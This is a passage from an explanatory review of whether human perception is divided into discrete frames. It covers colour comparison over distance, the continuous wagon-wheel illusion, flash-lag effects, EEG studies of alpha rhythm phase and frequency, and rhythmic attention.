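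People did best when the patches were 1 to 2 degrees apart, not when they touched. To be correct 79 percent of the time at the largest separation, they needed a red-green difference about 60 percent larger than at the best separation, and a blue difference about 30 percent larger. They did no worse when the patches fell on opposite sides of the visual field and their signals went to different halves of the brain.

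If people had a stock of only a hundred colour responses, they would do much worse than this. If they can distinguish a million colours side by side, each response would have to cover 10,000 of them. Colours vary in three dimensions, so each response would cover a block about 21 JNDs across. Someone who could compare only these responses would need a difference of about 13 JNDs in one dimension to be right 79 percent of the time. Danilova and Mollon's results suggest that people need less than two. Orange 23 and orange 27, four JNDs apart, should therefore be easy to tell apart even at ten degrees.

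Brightness fits Papineau's proposal somewhat better. Danilova and Mollon cite an earlier experiment in which people needed two or three times the difference in brightness when patches were about 4 degrees apart, but at most 1.3 times the difference in hue. Even so, if the number of distinguishable colours fell by a factor of 1.6 for red and green, 1.3 for blue and 3 for brightness, about 160,000 of the original million would remain. This estimate is rough because thresholds vary across the range of colours, but it is far more than a hundred.

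Danilova and Mollon also looked for a sign that people compare colours by category when the colours are far apart. If so, people might do best near pure yellow, where reddish and greenish colours meet. But at every distance, they did best with a yellowish green. In *Cerebral Iconics* (2018), the same researchers report that people can also compare the speed of motion and the purity of colours about as well when the stimuli are far apart as when they are close together.

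Papineau could reply that the difference detector also works over long distances, though his account of its purpose and the cells he identifies with it both concern neighbouring regions. Danilova and Mollon doubt that the brain has dedicated circuits for comparing every pair of distant places. They suggest that it sends a code for each colour to wherever the comparison takes place. Such codes would be fine-grained responses to single surfaces. If they are unconscious, conscious colours could still be few, but Papineau denies that the visual system produces a million such responses even unconsciously.

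Danilova and Mollon also tested single patches. Observers judged whether a patch was redder, or bluer, than the average of all those in the experiment, and were about as precise as when they compared two patches. But each patch still bordered a white background. In the red and green task, the colours lay on both sides of the background's value, so observers might have judged only whether the patch was redder than the background. This strategy would not have worked in the blue task, because most of those colours lay on the same side of the background. To judge blue so precisely, observers needed either a fine response to the patch itself or a detector that measured the size of its difference from the background as well as the direction.

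A coarse classifier could still succeed if one of its boundaries happened to lie near the average. To rule this out, an experimenter could repeat the test with the average at many different points. If people had only a small stock of fixed responses, their precision would be high near a boundary and poor elsewhere. If precision stayed high at every point, people would have to be able to judge single colours much more finely than a fixed stock of a hundred allows.

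Experiments on memory suggest that people have access to both a category and a finer value. Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues (2015) asked people to reproduce a colour, either while they could see it or after a short delay. In both cases, their answers shifted away from the boundaries between colour categories and towards the centres, and the shift was larger after the delay. Since it also occurred without a delay, memory cannot be its only cause. The researchers explain the results with a model in which people combine a category with an estimate of the particular shade. In this model, people's average answers still depend on the shade, whereas they should be the same for every shade in a category if people retained only the category.

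## Whether visual illusions reveal a frame rate

If vision takes in the world as a series of frames, real wheels should sometimes seem to turn backwards, as wagon wheels do in Westerns. A film camera records the wheel only at intervals, and the spokes look alike. The viewer's visual system matches each spoke to the nearest one in the next frame, which may lie in the wrong direction.

Engineers call this error temporal aliasing. Suppose that a striped wheel turns so that 10 stripes pass any given point each second (10 Hz), and that a system samples it 13 times a second. Between samples the pattern moves forward by

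10 / 13 = 0.77 of a cycle

where a cycle is the distance from one stripe to the next. A forward step of 0.77 looks exactly like a backward step of 0.23, which is shorter, so the wheel seems to turn backwards. A striped pattern reverses in this way when its rate lies between half the sampling rate and the full rate, in this case between 6.5 and 13 Hz. At exactly 13 Hz it seems to stand still.

Rogers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reversed Phi and the "Phenomenal Phenomena" Revisited* that when a wheel appears to turn backwards in a film, the effect reveals little about the visual system, because the reversal is already present in the images that reach the eye. A wheel that appeared to reverse in steady light would reveal more, because any sampling would have to happen in the viewer.

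### Wheels that reverse in steady light

In 1996 the neuroscientist Dale Purves and two colleagues reported that people do see such reversals in sunlight, and suggested that the visual system divides its input into episodes. *The wagon-wheel illusion in continuous light* (Andrews and Purves, 2005) explains how this effect differs from the one in films. In steady light the wheel never seems to stand still. It appears to turn in its true direction most of the time and in reverse at other times, and the first reversal can take seconds or minutes to appear.

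VanRullen, Reddy and Koch (2005), in *Attention-driven discrete sampling of motion perception*, found that the illusion was strongest when the pattern repeated about 10 times a second, however wide the stripes were. Aliasing would explain this, because it depends only on how often the pattern repeats. The illusion also nearly disappeared when people were not focusing their attention on the pattern, so the researchers proposed that attention does the sampling.

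They could then estimate the sampling rate. A striped pattern gives the strongest impression of motion when it moves a quarter of a cycle at a time, so it should give the strongest impression of backward motion when it moves three quarters of a cycle forward. If reversals peak at 10 Hz, the sampling rate s satisfies

10 / s = 3/4, so s = 13.3 Hz

This corresponds to one sample every 75 ms. *A motion illusion reveals the temporally discrete nature of visual awareness* summarises later EEG recordings that linked the illusion to activity near 13 Hz over the right parietal lobe, an area involved in attention to the timing of events.

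A fixed rate of 13.3 Hz would not explain every reversal, though. At that rate, a simple striped pattern should appear to reverse only between 6.7 and 13.3 Hz, but Andrews and Purves report reversals from about 2 to 20 Hz. Sampling at rates from 10 to 20 Hz, the range in the full model of VanRullen, Reddy and Koch, would reduce the lower limit only to 5 Hz.

### Competition between motion detectors

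The main rival explanation does not involve discrete samples. Some neurons detect motion by comparing the light at two nearby points, after delaying the signal from one of them. A neuron that prefers leftward motion can also respond weakly to stripes moving right, because one stripe passes the right-hand point shortly before the next stripe reaches the left-hand point. After long viewing, the neurons that signal the true direction adapt and respond less. The neurons for the opposite direction can then briefly determine which way the stripes appear to move.

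Keith Kline, Alex Holcombe and David Eagleman defended the rivalry explanation in 2004 with two findings. The lengths of the reversals followed a gamma distribution, with many short reversals and a few long ones. This is typical of rivalry, as when each eye sees a different picture and awareness switches between them. And when people watched two identical rotating objects at once, the two usually reversed at different times. If a single series of frames covered the whole scene, both objects should have reversed together.

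Andrews and Purves accept both findings but think sampling could still be involved. They argue that rivalry needs two competing directions of motion, and since the wheel moves in only one, the visual system has to produce the other, perhaps by sampling. They also suggest the brain tracks each object separately, so each could be sampled separately. The curve of reversal lengths therefore fits either explanation. The separate reversals do rule out scene-wide frames as the cause, which Andrews and Purves concede by proposing that objects are tracked separately.

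Andrews and Purves also argued that the detectors in the rival theory are tuned to speed, so they could not explain why the illusion depends on how often the pattern repeats. But the simplest version of such a detector, which subtracts the response of its mirror image, gives a striped pattern an average response proportional to

sin(2πfδ) × sin(2πd / λ)

where f is the rate at which the pattern repeats, δ the detector's delay, d the distance between its two points and λ the width of a cycle. With a delay of 25 ms, the response is strongest at 10 Hz whatever the width of the stripes. Kline and colleagues also noted that human vision is most sensitive to motion at around 10 Hz. So the peak at 10 Hz, which looked like evidence for sampling, fits the rival theory as well.

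Kline and Eagleman published a stronger objection in 2008. When two motions overlapped in the same place, viewers could see one reverse without the other, so even a separate series of frames for each part of the visual field would not explain the illusion. Viewers also saw reversals in patterns that did not repeat, such as a moving belt of sandpaper, although aliasing depends on confusing one part of a pattern with another that looks the same. Sampling could still reverse some of the belt's motion, because a random texture is mathematically a mixture of stripes of many widths, some of which would alias. But at any given speed the broader stripes would still appear to move forwards, so it is hard to see why the whole belt should reverse.

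Kline and Eagleman concluded that the illusion is a motion aftereffect that starts early. After people watch a waterfall for a while, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards. They suggested that watching a turning wheel for a while could similarly produce an impression of backward motion, which becomes visible while the wheel is still turning.

### Whether adaptation is enough

VanRullen tested whether neuronal adaptation explains the illusion in *The continuous Wagon Wheel Illusion depends on, but is not identical to neuronal adaptation* (2007). When he moved the wheel slowly across the visual field, so that no single group of neurons could adapt for long, the illusion tended to weaken. Adaptation therefore seems to contribute. But when he placed the wheel further from the centre of gaze, the illusion became weaker while the ordinary motion aftereffect became stronger. The two effects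 also responded differently to changes in the pattern's contrast.

These results count against the idea that the illusion is only an aftereffect. They count less against a theory in which adaptation only lets a weak opposing signal determine what is seen, because that signal might itself be weaker away from the centre of gaze. VanRullen, Pascual-Leone and Battelli (2008), in *The Continuous Wagon Wheel Illusion and the 'When' Pathway*, allow that both early motion detectors and later, attention-based processes may contribute.

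A more direct test used several wheels. If attention samples wheels in turn, each should get fewer samples as wheels are added, and the illusion should peak at a lower rate. If adaptation causes the illusion, there is no obvious reason for the peak to move. *Attentional sampling of multiple wagon wheels* (Macdonald, Cavanagh and VanRullen, 2014) showed 12 people one to four wheels for 40 seconds at a time, at rates from 2 to 12.5 Hz. Each wheel consisted of two striped patterns turning in opposite directions, one with higher contrast, which made the wheel's direction slightly ambiguous. The wheels actually reversed two to five times per trial. People counted the reversals they saw, and the researchers treated any extra ones as illusions.

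The first column of results below gives the average peak across individuals. The other two columns use the same factor of 4/3 as before, and the total assumes that people attend to one wheel at a time.

| Wheels | Illusion strongest at | Samples per wheel per second | Total samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 Hz | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 6.6 Hz | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 Hz | 8.5 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 Hz | 8.0 | 32.1 |

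The peak did fall, as the sampling theory predicted, but most of the fall came with the second wheel. If attention took a fixed number of samples per second and shared them equally, a 10 Hz peak for one wheel should have dropped to 5, 3.3 and 2.5 Hz with two, three and four wheels. To explain the results, attention would have to sample almost three times as fast with four wheels as with one. Macdonald and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that attention might instead sample all the wheels together but more slowly, take an irregular number of samples from each, or speed up as wheels are added. If all these possibilities are allowed, the theory no longer predicts how far the peak should fall.

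The researchers also found that the illusion was about as strong with four wheels as with one. They took this as evidence against adaptation, which should weaken when people divide their attention. But people counted a reversal in any of the wheels. If the wheels reverse independently, four wheels give people four times as many chances to see a reversal, so an unchanged total could mean that each wheel reversed less often.

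Supporters of adaptation could say that several wheels engage neurons tuned to lower rates than one wheel does. Macdonald and colleagues tested this by measuring how long the ordinary aftereffect lasted for one wheel and for four. Its length did not vary with the wheels' rate in either case, so they found no sign of a change in tuning. However, they tested only four people, and the aftereffect showed no tuning even with one wheel, so it may be a poor guide to the neurons behind the illusion.

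Holcombe, who had argued against frames, found a related limit with Wei-Ying Chen in 2013. People could track one object moving around a circle at up to about 7 Hz, but with three objects the limit fell below 3 Hz, close to what we would expect if the objects shared the tracking capacity equally. People may therefore attend to the objects in turn, which would be rhythmic sampling at most.

The two main explanations may both be wrong. Arnold, Pearce and Marinovic (2014), in *Illusory motion reversals and feature tracking analyses of movement*, found that the illusion depends on adaptation in cells that respond to how often a pattern repeats but not to its direction. An ordinary motion aftereffect requires direction-sensitive cells. They argue that their evidence is also inconsistent with perceptual snapshots.

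### Moving objects that seem too far ahead

Other illusions might reveal frames without relying on repeating patterns. In the flash-lag effect, a bar flashes exactly beside a steadily moving bar, but people see the moving bar ahead of the flash. In the Fröhlich effect, a moving object appears suddenly, but people first see it some way along its path.

Schneider (2018), in *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences*, of discrete sampling, explains both with one assumption. The visual system divides its input into frames of length D and records a moving object only at its last position in each frame. A flash stays in one place, so it does not matter when in the frame it occurs. On average it comes halfway through, which leaves the moving object time to travel on:

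average shift = speed × D / 2

If frames lasted 100 ms, an object moving at 20 degrees a second would seem one degree too far ahead on average. On individual trials, the error would range from zero, if the flash came at the end of a frame, to two degrees, if it came at the start.

The model also fits two variations. If the moving object stops at the moment of the flash, its last position is beside the flash, and people see no lag. If the object first appears at the same time as the flash and then moves, they still see the lag. The second result is hard to explain if the brain predicts where the object is going, because there is no earlier movement to base a prediction on. But a theory in which the brain averages the object's position over about 80 ms after the flash can explain both results without frames.

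Schneider therefore turned to more detailed data from Ikuya Murakami, in which a bar jumped to a random position every 127.5, 167 or 255 ms. Occasionally a light flashed for 8.5 ms, and observers said whether it was to the left or right of the bar. In the model, observers compare the flash with the bar's position at the end of the frame, so they should answer correctly if the bar has not moved by then and guess if it has. The model fitted the results at all three speeds with a single value of D for each of the three observers (152.5, 200.3 and 150.0 ms).

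The fit is impressive for such a simple model, but it does not require frames. A flash comes at a random point in a frame, so in the model people compare it with the bar's position after a random delay between zero and D. A continuous system whose delay varied in the same way would give identical results. Schneider himself regards conscious perception as fluid, and suggests that the brain fills in the movement between samples. His frames are a feature of the brain's processing, and experience could be continuous even if they exist.

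The frame lengths also disagree. The 75 ms samples that would explain the wagon wheel illusion would produce an average flash-lag of about 38 ms, but the published averages that Schneider cites are 60 to 78 ms. *Discretized Theta-Rhythm Perception Revealed by Moving Stimuli* (Nakayama, Motoyoshi and Sato, 2018) reports an even slower rhythm. When a window moves smoothly over a stationary striped pattern, people see a series of flickering snapshots, at 3 to 8 Hz across a wide range of displays. Since nothing on the screen jumps, the steps must come from the visual system. Dubois and VanRullen asked LSD users to match the trails they had seen behind moving objects to simulated films, and the users chose films with about 15 to 20 images a second. VanRullen suggests that such drugs either make a normally hidden rhythm visible or disable whatever hides it, but a drug might also create the effect.

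### Whether the two effects go together

Comparing individuals tests Schneider's model more sharply. People with longer frames should show both a larger flash-lag effect and a larger Fröhlich effect, so the two should correlate across people. Audrey Morrow and Jason Samaha found a correlation of −0.008, but their sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship. In 2023 Timothy Cottier and colleagues tested 106 people and found a correlation of 0.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.34. Even at the top of that range, the two effects would share only about 11 percent of their variation.

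Cottier, Turner and colleagues (2025) again found no reliable correlation between the two effects in a new study, *No Evidence That Resting-State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism Underlying Motion-Position Illusions*. Of its 61 participants, 18 had taken part in the earlier study. Neither effect correlated with the flash-jump effect, which Schneider's model also covers and in which people see a moving object change colour later along its path than it really does. None of the eight illusions in the study correlated with the frequency of people's alpha rhythm at rest.

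A defender of frames could still argue that their length depends on the task. Schneider thinks attention shortens them, for example, and people may attend differently in the two experiments. Alternatively, most people might have frames of nearly the same length, and other influences might produce the large differences between people. Those influences would have to be strong, because Cottier and colleagues note that some people consistently see no effect, or the opposite effect, in some of these illusions. Schneider's frames could make the flash-lag or Fröhlich effect small, but could not reverse it.

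Changes in one person's flash-lag from moment to moment may be more informative. In *Visual Entrainment at 10 Hz Causes Periodic Modulation of the Flash Lag Illusion*, Chota and VanRullen (2019) surrounded the display with a ring whose brightness varied 10 times a second, and the size of the flash-lag rose and fell at the same rate. A control experiment ruled out the ring's brightness at the moment of the flash as the cause. Chota and VanRullen concluded that a discrete sampling process produces the illusion.

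But the lag would also rise and fall if a rhythm merely made the brain process the flash faster at some times than others. Schneider's model predicts a more distinctive pattern. With 100 ms frames, the lag should shrink steadily from 100 ms for a flash at the start of a frame to zero for one at the end, then jump back to 100 ms when the next frame starts. If the flickering ring set the timing of the frames only roughly, averaging over many trials would blur this jump into a smooth wave. To find the jump, researchers would need to know when the frames began on each trial.

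## Whether brain rhythms set the timing of perception

The alpha rhythm is the leading candidate for a signal that marks when each frame begins. Its cycle of about 100 ms matches the frame length Stroud proposed, and the 13 Hz sampling rate some researchers infer from the wagon wheel illusion lies at the top of its range. If alpha sets the timing of perception, what people see should depend on alpha's phase when a stimulus arrives, and people with faster alpha rhythms should resolve time more finely. Other researchers look for rhythms in behaviour without recording from the brain.

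### Phase and detection

Much of the current interest in phase goes back to two studies from 2009. Niko Busch, Julien Dubois and Rufin VanRullen found that the phase of a brain rhythm just before a faint flash helped predict whether people would see it. Kyle Mathewson and colleagues found a similar effect for targets followed by a mask. *An EEGManyLabs study to test the role of the alpha phase* (Ruzzoli, Torralba Cuello and colleagues, 2023) reports that Mathewson's effect appeared when the alpha rhythm was strong, and that the brain's response to the target was larger at the phase where people saw it more often. Many researchers concluded that alpha inhibits vision in pulses, making the visual cortex easier to excite in one part of each cycle than in the other.

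Busch's effect was strongest near 7 Hz, just below the alpha range, and at the front of the head, whereas Mathewson's was in the alpha range and towards the back. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, the 2026 study by Pilipenko and colleagues, found effects in both places in its six observers, with the best phase at the front about half a cycle away from the best phase at the back. Electrodes at opposite ends of a single source would pick up that pattern, so one source could explain both locations.

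Several laboratories later found similar effects. In some experiments, a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex could make people see a brief spot of light, and whether they saw it depended on alpha phase. The pulse bypasses the eye, so the effect must arise in the brain. But Pilipenko and colleagues also list seven detection studies that failed to replicate the phase effect, either directly or in a related task. Busch took part in one of them and Mathewson in another.

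*Prestimulus EEG Power Predicts Conscious Awareness But Not Objective Visual Performance* (Benwell, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2017) reports the null result most relevant to awareness. Fourteen people saw a faint patch for 30 ms, said whether it was lighter or darker than the background, and rated how clearly they had seen it on a four-point scale. The phase of their brain rhythms predicted neither their accuracy nor their ratings at any frequency. The strength of the rhythm did predict the ratings, with weaker rhythms before the patches that people saw more clearly. The method could therefore detect a link between brain rhythms and awareness, but 800 trials per person may be too few to reveal a small effect of phase.

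### Sensitivity and the willingness to say yes

Most studies of phase had another weakness, which is that they counted only hits, the trials on which people correctly reported a target. People might get more hits at a certain phase because they see better or because they are readier to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting false alarms, the reports of a target that was not there:

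d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, increases when hits rise and false alarms fall. The criterion, c, decreases when both rise, which means the person needs less evidence to report a target.

Pilipenko and colleagues measured both sensitivity (d′) and criterion. On each trial, a patch of visual noise appeared for 8 ms to the left or right of centre, and half of the patches contained a faint vertical grating. The researchers adjusted the grating's contrast to keep d′ between 1.2 and 1.8, and grouped the trials into eight bins by alpha phase. Sensitivity averaged 1.54 and differed by about 0.21 between the best and worst phases, while the criterion did not vary reliably. For an observer with no bias towards either answer, that difference in sensitivity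 would raise accuracy from about 76 to 79 percent.

A comparison between the better and worse halves of the cycle gives an even smaller difference. The last column follows from the average rates:

| Half of the alpha cycle | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 71% | 15% | 1.59 |
| Worse | 69% | 16% | 1.49 |

Hits rose and false alarms fell at the better phase, which suggests that phase may affect vision by making the brain's own responses less variable. If the brain instead amplified its input at that phase, it would amplify the noise as well, and false alarms should rise slightly along with hits.

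Two further results support this explanation. Many patches appeared twice, and people answered more consistently when both copies arrived in the better half of the cycle, though only by one or two percentage points. Accidental patterns in the noise also influenced whether people reported a grating, and those with the wrong tilt or stripe width had more influence in the worse half of the cycle.

The main reservation about *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* is that it tested only six people. One reviewer objected in the published reviews that this is too few to support conclusions about people in general. Pilipenko and colleagues replied that the effect was individually significant in three of the six, which would happen by chance in only about two in a thousand experiments. This is good evidence that phase matters for some people,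 but the other three showed no reliable effect after thousands of trials each.

The figure of 0.21 may also be too high. Each eighth of the cycle contained about 670 usable trials per person, and with that many, chance alone would typically produce a swing of about 0.14, by a rough calculation. The researchers compared their results with shuffled trials to allow for chance, and the effect was narrowly significant (p = 0.046). They suspect, though, that their design hid part of the effect, because they kept adjusting the contrast and because the noise in the patches added variation.

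Two earlier studies that measured false alarms also found different patterns. In 2023, Tseng and colleagues found that hits varied with phase but found no significant change in sensitivity or criterion. In 2016, Sherman and colleagues found that the criterion varied, depending on what people expected to see. Pilipenko and colleagues point out that Tseng's team used the same fixed phases for everyone, although the best phase differs between people. This could explain why Tseng's results differ, and differences in expectation could explain why Sherman's do, but no one has directly tested either explanation.

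Phase might also affect how things look, not only whether people notice them. Williams and colleagues found in 2024 that alpha phase influenced a tilt illusion, in which a striped pattern looks tilted because of the pattern around it. A poster at the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes a related experiment with 12 people. Staring at a tilted pattern makes a later one seem to tilt the other way, and the size of this aftereffect depended on the alpha phase at which the first pattern appeared, but not reliably on the phase at which the second appeared. If these results hold up, phase influences the content of experience, at least for tilt. But the apparent tilt could vary smoothly with phase, so this would not show that experience is divided into units.

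### The replication by nine laboratories

#EEGManyLabs, a project that repeats influential EEG experiments in many laboratories, chose Mathewson's study as one of its targets. In its reply to reviewers, the team (2023) said that nine laboratories would each test 35 people on 1,152 trials each. That makes 315 people and about 363,000 trials, roughly ten times as many trials as Pilipenko and colleagues collected.

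The team fixed its criteria in advance. The replication will count as a success if the combined estimate from all the laboratories is significant at p < 0.02. The team will also calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. A factor above 6 will count as evidence for the effect, one below 1/6 as evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. The Bayes factor helps because a non-significant result alone could mean either that phase has no effect or that the experiment was too noisy to find one.

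Unless the evidence goes against an effect, four of the laboratories will run a second experiment with a target whose timing is less predictable. In the original design, the target always appears after the same short interval, so people can learn when to expect it, and their rhythms might adjust to that moment. With unpredictable intervals, any remaining effect would more plausibly come from a rhythm that runs regardless of the task.

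In October 2025, #EEGManyLabs' *Publications* page listed the study as having only an approved plan, and no results seem to have appeared since. A clear null result would count strongly against Mathewson's finding, but less strongly against phase effects in general, because the laboratories are copying the original analysis and the team acknowledges that researchers would now make many of the design choices differently. Pilipenko and colleagues, for example, allowed the best phase to differ between people.

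### Whether faster rhythms give finer timing

Evidence about frequency is more directly relevant to frames because it concerns how people separate events in time. Alfred Kristofferson, who proposed the 50 ms clock, reported in 1967 that people with faster alpha rhythms could detect a shorter interval between the end of a light and the end of a sound. The correlation was 0.64 among eight people and 0.74 among 13 others.

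Samaha and Postle revived the idea in 2015 with an experiment that presented equal numbers of single and double flashes. People with faster alpha rhythms tended to have lower two-flash thresholds, meaning they could separate flashes with shorter gaps between them. The correlation was about −0.5. Individuals also did better on trials when their rhythm was faster just before the flashes.

If each alpha cycle were a frame, we could predict the threshold itself. Suppose people see two flashes only when a frame boundary falls between them, and always recognise a single flash as single. They will be correct on 75 percent of all trials when a boundary separates half of the pairs, which happens when the gap is half a cycle:

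threshold = 1,000 / (2f) ms

where f is the person's alpha frequency in hertz. The threshold would be 62.5 ms at 8 Hz, 50 ms at 10 Hz and 40 ms at 12.5 Hz, which agrees well with the usual range of 40 to 60 ms. But a correlation shows only that thresholds tend to fall as frequency rises. It could be just as strong if thresholds changed by twice as much as the formula requires, or half as much, so the size of the change would be a better test of frames.

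Samaha and Romei combined 27 experiments on alpha frequency and the timing of vision, alone or together with hearing. The average correlation was 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.53, and the correlation was in the predicted direction in all 27. Differences in alpha frequency therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in people's timing.

Researchers may have left weaker results unpublished, and a few of the published correlations are larger than expected. Samaha and Romei estimated that it would take 252 unpublished experiments with no effect to make the correlation negligible. Researchers can also measure alpha frequency in several ways and report the most favourable one. When Samaha and Romei left out four studies that had tested many electrodes, the average correlation stayed the same. When they counted every reported correlation separately, it fell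 to 0.31, but over a third of those correlations came from one study with mostly null results, which therefore has a lot of weight in the lower figure.

*The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding* (Buergers and Noppeney, 2022) tested 20 people over several days. Alpha frequency did not reliably predict which people had finer timing or on which trials a person would do better. Samaha and Romei suggest several reasons for this result. The flashes appeared 15 degrees to the left, where many people have a blind spot in one eye, so some participants may effectively have done the task with one eye and others with two. Practised observers could also have judged by duration, because the single flashes and the pairs differed in length.

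These criticisms may explain why the experiment found no differences between people, especially in so small a group. They explain less well why the rhythm made no difference from trial to trial, since the blind spot stays in the same place. Samaha and Romei acknowledge that the experiment had enough trials for a better chance of finding that effect. They also warn that the usual measure of momentary frequency can change when only the strength of the rhythm changes, which casts some doubt on positive results too.

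Schoffelen, Pesci and Noppeney (2024) reviewed the field's methods in *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception*. They found that many designs allow more than one interpretation and that researchers analyse their data in very different ways. They want experiments that change the rhythm and measure the effect on timing, with methods that do not depend on each experimenter's choices.

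In the sound-induced flash illusion, a single flash with two beeps can look like two flashes if the second beep follows soon enough. In 2015 Roberto Cecere, Geraint Rees and Vincenzo Romei applied a weak alternating current to people's heads. The illusion occurred with longer gaps between the beeps when the current was slower than a person's own alpha rhythm, and required shorter gaps when it was faster. This is stronger evidence that the rhythm influences timing than a correlation would be.

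But the alpha rhythm could have this influence without dividing perception into frames. Samaha and Romei describe an explanation in which the first beep makes the visual cortex easier to excite one alpha cycle later, so a second beep arriving then can trigger the impression of a flash. A slower rhythm delays that moment, so the illusion occurs with longer gaps between the beeps. The cortex's excitability could rise and fall smoothly throughout.

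### Missed flashes and a one-second stream

The two-flash task has a similar ambiguity. Someone who reports one flash may have merged the two, or may have missed one because it came at a phase of the brain rhythm when detection is poor. The report supports discrete frames only if the flashes merged.

Marsicano, Deodato and Melcher (2026), in *Alpha oscillations and aperiodic neural dynamics jointly predict visual temporal resolution*, avoided the problem by using a stimulus that lasted about a second. Two sets of stripes with opposite tilts alternated in the same place. People saw a plaid when the sets alternated quickly and saw each set separately when they alternated slowly. Since each set appeared repeatedly, missing one appearance could not produce the plaid.

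Among 83 people, those with faster alpha rhythms at rest could separate the striped patterns at shorter intervals. The boundary between seeing a plaid and seeing separate stripes averaged 78 ms, which Marsicano and colleagues regard as close to the length of an alpha cycle. Researchers have also linked two-flash thresholds to alpha, but those are closer to half a cycle. A theory that ties both tasks to the rhythm should explain why their thresholds differ so much.

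The boundary also depended on what people had reported on the previous trial, averaging 86 ms after a plaid and 69 ms after separate stripes. If the boundary were exactly one alpha cycle, the rhythm would have to speed up from 11.7 to 14.6 Hz, which is outside the alpha range. People may have tended to repeat their previous answer without any change in what they saw, but even then, something besides the length of the cycle helps determine what they report.

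Marsicano and colleagues also measured the part of the EEG that is not rhythmic. The strength of the signal generally falls steadily as frequency increases, and rhythms such as alpha appear as bumps on this slope. People with steeper slopes gave more consistent answers, and the slope helped predict the boundary separately from alpha frequency. Many researchers interpret a shallow slope as a sign of noisier brain activity. If they are right, differences in noise might hide the effect of alpha in some experiments, which could help explain the conflicting results.

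### Faster rhythms and better vision

Faster alpha also seems to go with better vision in tasks that do not require people to separate events. In *Alpha frequency shapes perceptual sensitivity by modulating optimal phase likelihood*, Romei and Tarasi (2026) asked people to detect faint grey circles in a checkerboard shown for 59 ms. They analysed data from 116 people and sorted each person's trials by alpha frequency just before the checkerboard appeared. Accuracy was 76 percent and d′ was 1.65 on the fastest third of trials, against 72 percent and 1.46 on the slowest third. The criterion did not differ reliably overall, though it was closer to neutral on fast trials during one part of the period before the stimulus.

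Romei and Tarasi start from the idea that perception is discrete and that the brain samples a stimulus twice if it falls across two alpha cycles. For a stimulus shorter than one cycle, the chance of this is its duration multiplied by the alpha frequency:

0.059 s × 11 Hz = 0.65

0.059 s × 12 Hz = 0.71

A faster rhythm would therefore increase the chance of a second sample. But Romei and Tarasi also propose that a faster rhythm goes through more of its cycle while the stimulus is on the screen, so the stimulus is more likely to coincide with a phase that is good for seeing. The same multiplication gives the share of the cycle covered. Both explanations predict better detection at higher frequencies, but only the first requires discrete samples.

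A third possibility is that people have faster rhythms when they are more alert. In Romei and Tarasi's data, alpha frequency predicted accuracy as early as 1.5 seconds, or about 17 cycles, before the checkerboard, although the prediction was stronger and more consistent closer to the stimulus. A state that lasts seconds could improve performance without affecting how the brain divides up time. Samaha and Romei raise a similar possibility about differences between people, since those with faster alpha also tend to do better at many other mental tasks.

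This makes the correlation with two-flash thresholds harder to interpret. If faster alpha goes with better detection of a single stimulus, it could improve two-flash performance by making each flash easier to see. Experiments could test this by measuring how well people detect one flash and how well they separate two, then checking whether alpha frequency still predicts separation after controlling for detection.

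### Rhythms in behaviour after a cue

Part of the evidence for VanRullen's picture of attention as a blinking spotlight is purely behavioral: people's responses vary rhythmically with the delay after a cue. Without the cue, each trial would fall at a different phase of the rhythm, and averaging the trials would cancel it out.

In 2012 Ayelet Landau and Pascal Fries asked people to watch two patterns, one on each side of a screen, for a slight drop in contrast. After a flash around one pattern, detection on each side rose and fell about four times a second, peaking on one side when it was worst on the other, as if attention alternated between them.

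In 2013, Ian Fiebelkorn, Yuri Saalmann and Sabine Kastner showed people two bars and cued one end of one bar. Detection at the cued end varied at about 8 Hz. At two uncued places, one on each bar, it varied at about 4 Hz, in opposite phase. People were supposed to concentrate on the cued end throughout, so the result suggests that even sustained attention varies rhythmically.

Geoffrey Brookshire argued in 2022 that the usual analysis cannot show that such variation in performance is rhythmic. Researchers typically measure how strongly performance varies at each frequency, shuffle the delays many times, and see how often the shuffled data vary as strongly. Shuffling removes any rhythm, along with every other pattern in time. So if the real data vary more strongly than the shuffled data, this shows only that performance at one delay is related to performance at others.

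A process without any rhythm can have that property. In a simple example, performance x at each delay t is partly carried over from the delay before:

x(t) = a × x(t − 1) + e(t)

where a lies between 0 and 1 and e is a new random disturbance each time. If a is large, performance drifts slowly up and down with no fixed period. The delays in these experiments often cover about a second or less, and over 800 ms a 4 Hz rhythm completes only about three cycles. A random drift can easily rise and fall three times in that period. Brookshire simulated such processes and found that the usual method often identified them as rhythms. He then reanalysed published data with tests designed to detect only rhythms, and found no reliable evidence for them.

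Two replies soon followed. Fiebelkorn argued that Brookshire's stricter tests are so conservative that they would miss real rhythms of a plausible size. Landau, Fries and two colleagues argued that Brookshire had simulated the absence of a rhythm incorrectly, and that a correct simulation produces few false positives. They defended shuffling as a test for any pattern in performance over time that is locked to the cue. To test whether such a pattern is rhythmic, they recommended separating any peak at a particular frequency from the smooth background, much as Marsicano and colleagues did with EEG.

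Both sides can therefore agree that shuffling alone does not establish a rhythm. Fiebelkorn's reply implies that a rhythm could still be present in data that fail Brookshire's tests. Testing more delays over a longer period would help distinguish a rhythm from a drift, because only a rhythm should keep its frequency. But the effect of the cue may fade before enough cycles have passed.

Research on these rhythms has since extended to memory. Lu, Cai and Zhang (2026), in *Visual working memory guides attention rhythmically in humans*, report that working memory alternates between remembered items in a theta cycle (roughly 4 to 8 Hz). If so, the items take turns guiding visual attention. The alternation must affect which item has priority rather than which items people retain, because people do not forget each item several times a second.

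The same applies to Landau and Fries's patterns. People might attend to the left and right sides in turn while seeing both continuously. These cycles are also too long to be general frames of vision. A 4 Hz cycle lasts 250 ms, so the formula for flashes would give a threshold of 125 ms, more than twice what people typically need.

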